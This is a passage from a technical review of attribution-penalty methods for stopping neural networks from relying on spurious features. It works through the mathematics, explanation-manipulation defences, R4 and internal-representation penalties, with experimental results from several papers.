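These two objectives increased the agreement between explanations and outlines by up to 14 percentage points on average, but increased accuracy on the random-shortcut test by at most 1.6 points. Training on additional images that showed only the clothing increased that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The attribution objectives improved accuracy this little even though the researchers chose each $\lambda$ by accuracy on that same test, which favours every method. The averages include settings with weak shortcuts, where there was little to correct, so they understate what a method can do when the model relies strongly on the shortcut.

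The linear cases suggest why the additional images worked better. If an image shows the lungs and no tag, the model must predict the target from the lungs alone, so the data fix the lungs' weight at 1 and the tag's at 0. The same image also removes any proxy outside the lungs, which a penalty on the tag would leave available. A colour cast covers the clothing as well as the background, so cutting the clothing out of its background does not remove the cast. In that case the extra images helped less, and the attribution objectives came closer to matching them.

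## Zero gradient at the training points without insensitivity

Unlike a linear score, a neural network can have a different slope at every input. An attribution penalty constrains the slope only at the training examples, so a network can satisfy it by staying flat at those examples and rising between them.

### A binary feature with no gradient

Let $x$ be 1 if an X-ray carries a particular hospital's tag and 0 if it does not, and suppose the tag contributes this much to the output:

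$$f(x) = x - \frac{\sin(2\pi x)}{2\pi}, \qquad f'(x) = 1 - \cos(2\pi x).$$

| $x$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output $f(x)$ | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Gradient $f'(x)$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The gradient is zero at both values that occur in the data, yet adding the tag raises the output from 0 to 1. The straight line $f(x) = x$ also outputs 0 without the tag and 1 with it, but its gradient is 1. The two functions therefore have the same task loss, but the curved one has a lower penalty.

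The same construction works for any differentiable model that uses a binary feature $x$. Replacing $x$ with $s(x) = x - \sin(2\pi x)/(2\pi)$ leaves every prediction the same, since $s(0) = 0$ and $s(1) = 1$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $x$ then contains the factor $s'(x)$, which is zero at both values. The penalty of Ross and colleagues therefore falls to zero, although the model relies on the tag as much as before. The facade networks for text also exploited the gaps between real inputs, but their gradients were steep even though the output didn't change.

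A network with only two ReLU neurons can have zero gradient at every training point and still be sensitive to its input. The function $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.25) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.75)$ is 0 up to $x = 0.25$, rises with slope 2 until it reaches 1 at $x = 0.75$, and is flat from there.

Weight decay discourages this solution but doesn't rule it out. A neuron with input weight $w$ and output weight $u$ changes the slope by $|uw|$ and adds at least $2|uw|$ to the sum of squared weights. A step that rises by 1 over a width $r$ needs one neuron to start the slope of $1/r$ and another to stop it, so it adds at least $4/r$, which is never less than 4. A single neuron whose output rises steadily from 0 to 1 adds 2. If the network can classify from the lungs with one such neuron, weight decay and the penalty together favour the lungs. If using the lungs takes many neurons, the flat step on the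 tag may add less to the sum.

Integrated gradients detect the step. At $x = 1$ with baseline 0, the score is

$$(1 - 0)\int_0^1 \big(1 - \cos(2\pi\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha = 1,$$

which is the full effect of the tag. Completeness guarantees this for any curve between the two values. At $x = 0$ the input equals the baseline, so the score is zero. A penalty on integrated gradients would therefore ignore X-rays without the tag, even if adding the tag to one of them would change its prediction.

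In their 2023 paper on perturbations, Heo and colleagues tested a penalty on integrated gradients and a plain gradient penalty on their decoy digits. The integrated gradients penalty reached 26.7% test accuracy, compared with 72.5% for the gradient penalty. They don't explain the result. If they used a black baseline, one possible reason is that integrated gradients gives every black pixel in the decoy a score of zero, however much the network relies on it.

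### Words have no values in between

Text consists entirely of inputs like the binary tag, because a sentence contains either "he" or "she" and nothing halfway. A language model represents the two words by embeddings $e_{\text{he}}$ and $e_{\text{she}}$. The gradient at $e_{\text{he}}$ gives an estimate of what swapping the words would do:

$$f(e_{\text{she}}) - f(e_{\text{he}}) \approx \nabla f(e_{\text{he}})\cdot(e_{\text{she}} - e_{\text{he}}).$$

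This estimate is exact if the output is linear between the two embeddings. If the output follows the sine example along that line, the estimate is 0 but the true difference is 1. A penalty on the gradient at real words can therefore reach zero in a classifier that still depends on the pronoun.

Integrated gradients with "he" as the baseline and "she" as the input add up to the exact difference between the model's outputs on the two sentences. When only one word changes, running the model on both sentences gives the same number with less computation. A developer who wants a classifier to ignore pronouns can penalise that difference directly, or train on both versions of each sentence with the same label. Integrated gradients are more useful when several words change at once and the developer wants to know how much each one contributed. Those contributions depend on the gradients at points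 between word embeddings, which the training text does not constrain.

### How sharply the output bends

Bounding the second derivative closes this gap. Suppose $|f''| \le M$ and $f$ has zero slope at two points a distance $\Delta$ apart. At a distance $t$ from the nearer point, the slope is at most $Mt$ in size. Integrating this bound shows that $f$ changes by at most $M\Delta^2/4$ between the two points. A rise of 1 between $x=0$ and $x=1$ therefore needs a second derivative of at least 4 in size somewhere, and in the sine example it reaches $2\pi \approx 6.3$. Guaranteeing a rise of at most 0.1 requires $M \le 0.4$.

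Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, connected the same property to attacks that alter an image and leave the weights alone. They looked for a changed image $x_{\text{adv}}$ that minimises

$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the explanation, $h^t$ is the heatmap the attacker wants and $g$ is the network's output. For each of six explanation methods they ran this on 100 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, using the heatmap of another random photograph as the target. After a few thousand steps of gradient descent the heatmaps closely matched their targets, and the changes to the photographs were hardly visible. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was about 0.001.

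Their explanation is geometric. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. If a tiny step along the surface turns the gradient sharply, the surface must bend sharply there. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let $d(p, p_0)$ be the length of the shortest route along the surface between $p$ and $p_0$. Dombrowski and her co-authors proved that, near a point where the gradient does not vanish,

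$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p, p_0) \le \beta C\,d(p, p_0),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface in that region and $C$ depends on the weights. The theorem covers networks that use softplus, a rounded version of ReLU given by $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x})$. A larger $\beta$ brings softplus closer to ReLU, so the bound grows without limit as a network approaches the ReLU networks that people usually train.

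As a remedy, they computed each explanation from a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU and $\beta$ around 1. This recovered the original heatmaps of manipulated images and resisted attacks on the smoothed explanation itself. It needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. They proved that the two methods give nearly the same explanation for a network with one layer.

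Smoothing an explanation in this way does not change the model's output, so any reliance on the tag remains. A smoothed score can show that reliance only if the smoothing covers a wide enough range of inputs. In the sine example, averaging the gradient at $x = 0$ over random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ gives $1 - e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2}$, which is 0.18 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.99 for $\sigma = 0.5$. If the noise is much smaller than the distance between the feature's real values, the smoothed score barely shows the step.

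### Training networks to bend less

In a second paper, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) changed the network itself. The gradient's change along a path is the integral of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, along that path. If the Hessian's norm never exceeds $H^*$, moving the input along a path of length $L$ therefore changes the gradient by at most $H^*L$. They also proved that $H^*$ is at most a sum of products of the layers' weight norms, multiplied by bounds on the first and second derivatives of the activation function.

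The result suggests three ways to make the gradient more stable. Weight decay shrinks the weight norms, softplus with a small $\beta$ limits the second derivative of the activation to $\beta/4$, and developers can add the squared norm of the Hessian $H$ to the training loss. Computing the whole Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel, so Dombrowski and colleagues estimated its squared norm. They drew a random vector $v$ and differentiated $v \cdot \nabla g(x)$ to get $Hv$, whose average squared length equals the squared norm of $H$.

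On CIFAR-10, they added noise to test images and correlated each explanation with the one for the clean image.

| Explanation | Ordinary network | Network with all three measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

These experiments used random Gaussian noise, although the theory concerns deliberate attacks, which are harder to resist. Among the smoothing measures, moderate weight decay raised accuracy, but strong weight decay lowered it drastically, and a large Hessian penalty also lowered it.

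In *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021) avoided second derivatives by fine-tuning a copy of a trained network on extra points around each image. Some points lay along the direction of the original explanation and others off to the side. The copy was trained to give each sideways point the same output as the original network gave at the point it branched from. This makes the output depend only on movement along the explanation. On FashionMNIST, under the strongest attack that did not aim for a particular heatmap, the rank correlation between the explanations before and after the attack was 0.69, compared with 0.54 for the softplus method. Accuracy was 88.4% for the copies trained with the smallest perturbations and 87.0% for those trained with the largest.

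Stability alone does not reduce reliance on a marked feature. The linear score $f(x) = x$ has a constant gradient but depends completely on the tag. The method of Tang and colleagues even aims to preserve the original network's explanation, so a network that relies on the tag would keep relying on it. Smoothing helps with spurious features only when combined with a penalty that pushes their gradients to zero at the training examples. Smoothing then keeps those gradients small near the examples.

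### What a gradient penalty costs in smoothness

Heo and colleagues (2023) examine how much smoothing this combination needs. Their first example is a small network trained on points in a plane. The horizontal coordinate should decide the class and the vertical one is a nuisance, so an ideal class boundary is vertical. With a gradient penalty on the vertical coordinate and no weight decay, the boundary is nearly vertical at every training point but curves between them. With strong weight decay, it becomes straight. Training with interval bound propagation on the vertical coordinate gives a nearly vertical boundary without any weight decay.

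Two theorems generalise the example. They use a Gaussian process instead of a neural network. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which the data then narrow down. The prior favours smooth functions, and a length scale $\theta_i$ controls how far one must move along feature $i$ before the function changes much. Heo and colleagues give $1/\theta_i^2$ a Gamma distribution with mean $q$, so a small $q$ favours very smooth functions. The predicted function is the average of the possible functions, weighted by their probability given the data.

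Theorem 1 models the gradient penalty by telling the Gaussian process that the derivative with respect to the second, irrelevant feature is zero at every training point. Moving that feature by $\delta$ then changes the function by

$$f\big(x + (0,\delta)\big) - f(x) \;\ge\; 2\delta q\;\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\big),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for a quantity that grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. The lower bound shrinks only if $q$ does, which would smooth the function in every direction, including along the feature that matters. Heo and colleagues point out that a separate length scale for each feature would solve this, but a neural network has no such setting.

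The proof assumes that $\delta$ is much smaller than the distance from $x$ to every training point along the second feature, so it describes the gaps between training points, where the sine function rises. The inequality cannot hold for all data, because if every label is zero, the predicted function is constant at zero. The $\Theta$ hides factors that depend on the labels and may be zero or negative, so Theorem 1 is better evidence for how hidden reliance scales with smoothness than for a guaranteed minimum.

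Theorem 2 models training on perturbed inputs. It calls an input covered if the trained function has a small loss there, and defines $C$ as the largest distance along the irrelevant feature from any input to the nearest covered one. Then

$$\big|f\big(x + (0,\delta)\big) - f(x)\big| \le 2\,C\,q\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max},$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the function's largest value and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance along the second feature from an input to a training point. The developer can now reduce the change by covering more inputs instead of making $q$ small.

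This proof also has a weak step, which bounds the slope at a point by a multiple of the function's value there. The bound fails wherever the function crosses zero with a nonzero slope. The qualitative argument still holds, because if the loss is small for every value of the irrelevant feature, the output cannot vary much with that feature. The argument does not settle whether training achieves this, since $C$ depends on the result of training.

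Heo and colleagues also give a bound for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. If the marked gradients are exactly zero at the training points, a change of size $\|\Delta x\|$ in the marked features moves the output by at most a constant times $\|\Delta x\|$ times the sum of the squared weights. For a single feature, the slope is at most a quarter of that sum, because a function that is flat at both ends must gain its slope and then lose it. The same bound implies that the flat step needs a sum of squared weights of at least 4.

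### Training on perturbed features

The alternative is to train the network to give the right answer when the marked features change. For each training example, Heo and colleagues add a second loss, computed after altering the masked features:

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \epsilon \odot m), y\big),$$

where $m$ is the mask, $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature, and no feature moves by more than $\kappa$. They approximated the maximum in three ways. One averages the loss over random noise. Another uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for the most harmful perturbation in several small steps. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a limit that no perturbation of the allowed size can exceed.

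Random noise works badly when many features carry the spurious signal, as in the earlier example of one noisy relevant feature among many exact copies of the target. With $K = 10$ and $D = 100$ copies, the relevant feature gets a weight of only $10/110 \approx 0.09$, because averaging the 100 copies cancels most of the noise that training adds to them.

This calculation applies only to random noise. In a linear model, the worst perturbation changes the output by $\kappa$ times the sum of the irrelevant features' absolute weights, and this sum doesn't fall when the weight is spread over more features. For PGD and IBP, the problem must come from approximating the maximum for a nonlinear network, which Heo and colleagues also mention.

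They tested the methods on four image datasets. In the decoy digits, a decoy beside each digit reveals its label. In the plant data, the networks must recognise diseased leaves but tend to use the nutrient solution in the background, so the test images have a uniform background. The skin lesions are the ISIC images with coloured patches. The fourth dataset contains six classes of photographs from Salient ImageNet, where people marked the spurious regions. Its measure is relative core sensitivity, which compares accuracy under noise in the spurious region with accuracy under noise in the relevant region, and 100 is the best value. The other columns give worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group of images. The groups are the classes for digits and plants, and the combinations of class and patch for lesions.

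| Training method | Decoy digits | Plants | Skin lesions | Salient ImageNet (sensitivity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% | 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% | 52.5 |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% | – |
| PGD | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% | 58.7 |
| IBP | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% | – |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% | 65.0 |
| IBP and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% | – |

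Combining a robust method with the gradient penalty helped much less on the other datasets than on the digits, and on the plants PGD did slightly better without the penalty. The skin lesion results are uncertain because the gradient penalty's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.4 points over three runs.

The digit results probably overstate how well all the methods would work in practice, because Heo and colleagues chose the settings using validation images whose decoys did not match the digit, and a developer may have no such images. The combined method also needed a suitable strength for both terms. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 95.8% to 57.2% when they reduced the gradient penalty's weight from 1 to 0.0001, and to 40.1% when they instead reduced the size of the perturbations to 0.0001.

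Training on the skin lesions took 2.3 times as long with the gradient penalty as without masks, 2.2 times as long with IBP and 4.9 times as long with PGD. IBP is faster than PGD, but its bounds become too loose in large networks, so Heo and colleagues recommend it only for networks with fewer than four layers.

### Penalising the steepest gradient nearby

Ghitu and colleagues kept the gradient as the thing to penalise but required it to stay small in a neighbourhood of each example. Their method, R4, minimises

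$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon} \big\|m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi)\big\|_2 ,$$

so the penalty is the largest masked gradient that any change of size up to $\epsilon$ in the masked features can produce. For the sine function at $x = 0$, the ordinary penalty is zero. The R4 term is 0.19 for $\epsilon = 0.1$, 1 for $\epsilon = 0.25$, and 2 for $\epsilon = 0.5$ or more.

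Finding the exact maximum is not feasible for a real network, so three methods approximate it. Rand-R4 samples random changes and keeps the worst, while Adv-R4 searches for a bad one by gradient steps. Both can miss the true maximum, so they give no guarantee. Cert-R4 uses interval arithmetic, carrying a lower and an upper limit for each number through the network and back again, to compute an upper bound on the true maximum.

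As printed, the image versions of all three measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the training example, while the objective measures how large the gradient is. If a network's output rises linearly with the tag, its gradient is constant, so the printed formulas would give it no penalty. Unless the code also penalises the size of the gradient, it would not discourage this simplest form of reliance on the tag.

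The theoretical argument for R4 starts from a limit $\delta^*$ on the masked gradient throughout the neighbourhood. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that changing the masked features by at most $\epsilon$ changes the output by at most

$$\delta^*\epsilon\Big(1 + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big).$$

The term $\delta^*\epsilon^2/2$ comes from a Taylor expansion and relies on the paper's claim that a bound on the gradient also bounds the Hessian. The claim is false. The function $-10^{-5}\cos(1000x)$ has a gradient of $0.01\sin(1000x)$, which never exceeds 0.01, but its second derivative reaches 10.

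The conclusion is nevertheless true, and the proof is shorter without the Hessian. By the mean value theorem, there is a point $z$ on the straight line between $x$ and the changed input $x'$ such that

$$f(x') - f(x) = \nabla f(z)\cdot(x' - x).$$

The two inputs differ only in the masked features, so only the masked part of the gradient affects the change in output. Since $z$ lies in the same neighbourhood, that part has length at most $\delta^*$, and the output changes by at most $\delta^*\epsilon$. For ReLU networks, which have kinks, integrating the gradient along the line between the inputs gives the same bound.

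The tighter bound removes one of the reasons that Ghitu and colleagues give for preferring R4. They argue that combining IBP with a gradient penalty neglects the $\delta^*\epsilon^2/2$ term, but the bound doesn't need that term. They also compare the methods on a linear model with $k$ irrelevant features, and find that robust training allows the irrelevant weights to be larger by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. The factor arises because they limit each weight separately. In a linear model, the largest change in output over a ball of radius $\epsilon$ is exactly $\epsilon$ times the length of the masked gradient, so limiting either one limits the other. Without these two arguments, the case for R4 depends on its experiments.

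### Results on images and text

Ghitu and colleagues ran experiments on the original kind of decoy digits, which have a patch in the corner, and on skin images with similar patches. They also used decoy film reviews that began with "spielberg" if positive and "jonah" if negative. In the test reviews, one of the two names appeared at random. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training method | Decoy digits | Decoy skin images | Decoy reviews | Skin lesions | Plants |
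|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 22.4% | 48.4% | 0.1% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Penalty on SmoothGrad | 85.3% | 70.8% | 68.6% | 64.6% | 61.9% |
| IBP and gradient penalty | 88.1% | 70.1% | – | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5% | 70.5% | 83.0% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7% | 78.1% | – | 71.5% | 82.3% |

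Cert-R4 has the highest value on three of the four image datasets. Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 improve less consistently on the older methods, and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. On the plants, for example, the standard deviation was 21 points for the gradient penalty and 29 for Rand-R4. Replacing the gradient with SmoothGrad helped little anywhere, as expected from the sine example if the noise was small.

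Cert-R4 also did far better on a measure of how much the masked gradient can vary around each example. On the decoy skin images the value was 1.3, compared with about 5,800 for the gradient penalty. But the measure is a limit computed with interval arithmetic, and Cert-R4 minimises the same kind of limit in training. These limits can be very loose for networks trained in other ways, so a value in the thousands does not show that the gradient varies that much. Cert-R4's accuracy also fell rapidly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers from the one they had tuned it for.

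Words cannot be moved by small amounts, so in the BERT experiments on reviews, Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 replace marked words with others from a list of spurious words. Rand-R4 picks the replacements at random, while Adv-R4 goes through the marked words in order and picks the replacement with the largest gradient. Both then penalise the gradient at the new words.

This still checks the gradient only at real words. Suppose the output is flat at both "spielberg" and "jonah" but rises between them, as in the sine example. The penalty is then zero for either name, but the classifier's output still depends on which name appears. Adv-R4's 83.0% suggests that not all of BERT's reliance on the name took this form, though the standard deviation was 12 points. Requiring the same output for both names would rule this out.

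### Weight decay did much of the work

In a further experiment, Ghitu and colleagues gave masks to a shrinking share of the training examples and kept every other setting the same. Accuracy hardly changed for any method that used weight decay, which raises the question of what the masks contributed. They inferred that weight decay may be the main factor in how much these methods rely on spurious features, or that the methods at least can't do without it.

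They then varied weight decay and the share of masked examples together. On the decoy digits, the accuracy of the older methods fell quickly when weight decay moved away from its tuned value, but did not vary with the share of masks. Adv-R4 showed a similar but slightly weaker effect. They had trained Cert-R4 on the digits without weight decay, but adding some made little difference, and its accuracy collapsed only when there were no masks. On the decoy skin images, masks mattered a little more, but weight decay still had a large effect on the gradient penalty and on its combination with IBP.

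In a separate comparison, Ghitu and colleagues found that the gradient penalty and IBP deteriorated quickly as masks became scarcer, while R4 held up better. To isolate the effect of the masks, they reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masks. But the accuracy of the older methods depended on weight decay and not on the share of masks, so their decline probably came mostly from the weaker weight decay.

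The finding fits the theory of Heo and colleagues, in which a gradient penalty works only if the function is smooth. It also makes improvements in accuracy harder to interpret, because they may come from weight decay alone. A developer can check by training a network with the same weight decay and no masks. If it does about as well, the attribution penalty has added little.

### Outside the radius and outside the mask

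All the methods that examine a neighbourhood leave the network unconstrained outside it. Suppose a network has to be flat within 0.3 of both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. It can still rise by 1 in the remaining gap of 0.4. This step needs a sum of squared weights of at least $4/0.4 = 10$, compared with 4 for a step that must be flat only at the two points, so a wider radius and weight decay reinforce each other. Only a radius of 0.5 or more closes the gap. The radius therefore has to reach from one realistic value of the feature to the next, which for a hospital tag means replacing one printed tag with another.

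Heo and colleagues tested a change of this kind on the skin lesions. They took the non-cancerous images with a patch and painted over it with its average colour, which resembles the surrounding skin. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with PGD, from 98.5% to 81.6% with IBP, and from 99.6% to 82.5% with IBP and the gradient penalty. Only the patch changed, so these drops directly measure reliance on it, although accuracy after removal varied by 10 to 17 points between runs. Either the replacement was a larger change than the training covered, or the training had not made the loss small enough within its radius.

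The plant images show the same limit more gradually. Adding noise to the background lowered worst-group accuracy as the noise grew:

| Noise level | No masks | Gradient penalty | PGD and gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5% | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 38.1% | 53.4% | 60.6% |
| 30 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 50.8% |

The combined method held up best, but none of the networks became indifferent to the background.

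A larger radius doesn't help with features that the mask omits. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that a network which gives up one shortcut may rely more on another, and regard this as a problem of finding the shortcuts and drawing accurate masks. Drawing larger masks is risky because they can also suppress relevant features. When Ghitu and colleagues deliberately corrupted the masks, the ones that were too large did the most damage for this reason, while the ones that were too small had little effect on R4. Even a perfect guarantee for the marked feature doesn't prevent the network from using a proxy. In the loan example where marital status copies gender, R4's penalty on gender is zero for any radius, although the scores still depend on gender through marital status.

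## Penalties on internal representations

A mask suits a spurious feature that occupies known pixels or words. But the water behind a bird fills different pixels in every photograph, and a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user is not tied to any particular word. Developers can still penalise such features if they can find them inside the network. Each layer turns the input into a list of numbers called an activation, and inputs that share a concept, such as "water in the background", often have activations shifted in a common direction. An attribution penalty can penalise attribution to that direction, as the earlier penalties did for marked pixels.

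Dreyer and colleagues penalised gradients with respect to internal activations in *From Hope to Safety* (2024). Fel, Kowal and colleagues have since tested the idea at length on image classifiers and language models in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). They work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability methods, or ways of finding out how a model arrives at its outputs. Goodfire has a stake in the results because it plans to use interpretability to guide training (*intentional design*) and asks organisations that train or fine-tune models to get in touch (*Understand + Edit + Interpret AI*).

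### A direction instead of a mask

The method splits the network at a chosen layer. The part below, the encoder, turns an input into an activation $z$. The part above, the readout, turns $z$ into a score $s(z)$, such as the raw score for a class. The developer collects examples with and without the unwanted concept, averages the activations of each set to get $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, and takes the difference of means, scaled to length 1:

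$$v = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|}.$$

Training then minimises the task loss plus

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(z, v)^2\big],$$

where $\nu$ is the attribution of the score to the direction $v$. Fel and colleagues compare seven attributions, including these four:

| Attribution | Formula for $\nu(z,v)$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $\nabla s(z)\cdot v$ |
| Gradient times input | $(\nabla s(z)\cdot v)\,(z\cdot v)$ |
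| Noise | $s(z + \xi v) - s(z)$ for a random number $\xi$ |
| Shuffle | $s(z') - s(z)$, where $z'$ is $z$ with another example's value of $z\cdot v$ |

The shuffle version measures how much the score changes when the concept's coordinate takes another realistic value. It would penalize a readout that is flat at the training activations and rises between them, which the gradient penalty would miss.

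If the readout is linear, $s(z) = w\cdot z + b$, and the encoder stays fixed, the choice of penalty hardly matters. Fel and colleagues prove that all seven penalties are then zero exactly when $w\cdot v = 0$. If some readout fits the data as well as possible and also ignores $v$, every positive $\lambda$ leads to such a readout. This is the case of the lungs and the hospital tag that always coincide, but with internal representations instead of inputs.

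They also object that a penalty on the gradient of the loss becomes zero once a linear readout fits the data exactly, even if the readout uses only the spurious concept. They direct this objection at Ross and colleagues, but it applies better to Dimanov and colleagues' loss.

The choice of direction matters more than the choice of attribution. Suppose an activation has two components, $z_1 = b + c$ and $z_2 = c$, where $b$ is the background (1 for water, −1 for land) and $c$ is the bird (1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird). Changing the background moves only $z_1$, so the difference of means points along $(1, 0)$. A penalty on that direction leaves the score $z_2 = c$, which depends only on the bird.

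A linear probe trained to detect the background as accurately as possible would instead compute $z_1 - z_2 = b$, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. Penalising that direction makes the two weights equal. The score $(z_1 + z_2)/2 = c + b/2$ then has no penalty but still depends on the background.

The example assumes that bird and background vary separately in the images used to find the direction. If they always coincide, the difference of means points along $(2, 1)$. A score that ignores this direction is a multiple of $z_1 - 2z_2 = b - c$, which is zero on every training image, so it can't separate the classes. The developer therefore needs a few images that break the correlation. In the bird experiments described below, penalties along the difference of means gave about 90% worst-group accuracy with a fixed encoder, compared with about 80% for a logistic probe and just over 60% for a probe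 fitted by least squares.

### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds is a standard dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water scenes, and the classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Fel and colleagues built a version with 2,066 training birds in which every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, so the background predicts the label as well as the bird does. The test set shows each of 256 birds on both backgrounds, which gives four groups of 128 images.

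The network was DINOv2, a pretrained image model that summarises a picture in 384 numbers, with a small classifier on top. The researchers found the background direction by showing the network 64 birds, each on both backgrounds, and averaging the difference between each bird's two activations. They did not label which birds were waterbirds.

The network reached 51.6% worst-group accuracy without a penalty. When the researchers trained all the weights with a penalty at the last layer, it reached between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the attribution. When they froze the encoder and trained only the readout, accuracy exceeded 94% with all seven penalties.

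Because every test bird appears on both backgrounds, these accuracies directly measure reliance on the background. Each accuracy is an average of only three training runs, but the gap to 51.6% is far too large to be due to chance. The ranking among the penalties is less certain, since the difference between 93% and 97.7% amounts to six images in a group of 128. Fel and colleagues also show Grad-CAM heatmaps that move from the background to the bird, but these add little evidence beyond the accuracies.

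The confounding is artificial, which makes the problem easier than most real ones. Pasting the same bird onto two scenes gives pairs of images that differ only in the background, so their average difference is a clean estimate of the direction. Few hospitals could supply images of the same lungs with and without a disease marker. A developer who does have such pairs could also train the network to give both images the same output, without estimating a direction.

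### Re-encoding along another direction

A network with a trainable encoder can build its own proxy, whereas in the example where marital status copied gender, the data already contained one. When Fel and colleagues kept the penalised direction fixed at its original value $v_0$, worst-group accuracy rose, but the difference of means between water and land images gradually turned away from $v_0$. The readout became insensitive to the old direction while the encoder encoded the background along a new one, where the penalty didn't apply.

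A small linear model explains why. The input consists of intended features and one unwanted feature $x_u$, the encoder computes $z = Wx$, and the output is $w\cdot Pz$. The projection $P$ removes the direction that encodes $x_u$ at the start, which is what a very strong penalty would achieve. Let $W_u$ be the column of $W$ that multiplies $x_u$, and let $\delta$ be the prediction error. Under gradient descent with very small steps,

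$$\frac{dW_u}{dt} = -\,(Pw)\;\mathbb{E}[\delta\,x_u].$$

The part of $W_u$ along the removed direction gets no gradient, so it doesn't change. A new part grows along $Pw$, the direction that the readout already uses for the intended features. The growth begins at once, because removing $x_u$ makes the errors correlate with $x_u$. If the best linear predictor gives $x_u$ the weight $\beta_u$, and $x_u$ has variance 1 and is independent of the other features, then $\mathbb{E}[\delta x_u] = -\beta_u$ immediately after the removal. The first step of size $\eta$ restores a weight of $\eta\|Pw\|^2\beta_u$, which is 1% of the original reliance when $\|Pw\| = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$.

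The formula also implies that the pressure stops if the intended features can explain the labels completely, as the birds can, because the errors then shrink and their correlation with the background disappears. With the biased loan officers, whose decisions partly depended on gender itself, the correlation would persist as long as the model ignored gender.

The remedy is to recompute the direction during training. Fel and colleagues did so every 100 steps in their main experiments. In a separate study with ten runs per setting, they applied the gradient-times-input penalty and recomputed the direction every 50, 500 or 5,000 steps. When they recomputed it every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. At longer intervals, the attribution along the current direction grew back between updates, and accuracy dropped temporarily after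 each one. The right interval depends on how fast the encoder re-encodes the concept, and therefore on the learning rate.

How much the model relies on the unwanted feature also depends on the length of training. Suppose this feature has a correlation of 0.95 with a combination of the intended ones. In a simplified version of the linear model with a fixed projection, the intended features quickly replace much of the unwanted feature's contribution, while reliance on the unwanted feature returns more slowly. Stopping when the intended features carry the most weight leaves 53% of the original reliance and recovers about 98% of the lost performance. If training continues to convergence, all of the reliance returns. A short experiment can therefore make an intervention look more durable than it is. Fel and colleagues leave the effect of longer training to future work.

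### To stop reading or to stop encoding

Once the direction tracks changes in the encoder, the network can satisfy the penalty either by making the readout stop responding to the background or by making the encoder stop representing it. The form of the attribution influences which occurs.

Let $g = \nabla s(z)\cdot v$ be the slope of the score along the direction $v$, and let $a = z\cdot v$ be the activation's coordinate on it. Shrinking $a$ does not reduce the plain gradient penalty $g^2$, and in a ReLU readout this penalty gives the encoder no gradient. The gradient-times-input penalty $(g\,a)^2$ falls if either factor shrinks, and the encoder controls $a$ directly.

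The experiments match this. Under the gradient penalty, the average activations of the four groups moved but stayed apart, so the background could still be read from them. Under the gradient-times-input penalty, the averages for the same kind of bird on land and on water merged.

Fel and colleagues used AUROC to measure how readable the background was. AUROC is the probability that a reader scores a random image with the concept above a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original direction kept an AUROC near 1 under the gradient, SmoothGrad and noise penalties. Under the most accurate penalties, its AUROC fell towards chance, and a newly trained nonlinear reader also failed.

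They tested the explanation by scaling the training signal that reaches the encoder through $a$. When the signal was weak, the background stayed as readable as in an unpenalised network. Above a threshold, the original direction abruptly stopped detecting the background, and a larger $\lambda$ lowered that threshold. A developer can therefore prevent this by blocking the signal through $a$, so that only the readout can lower the penalty.

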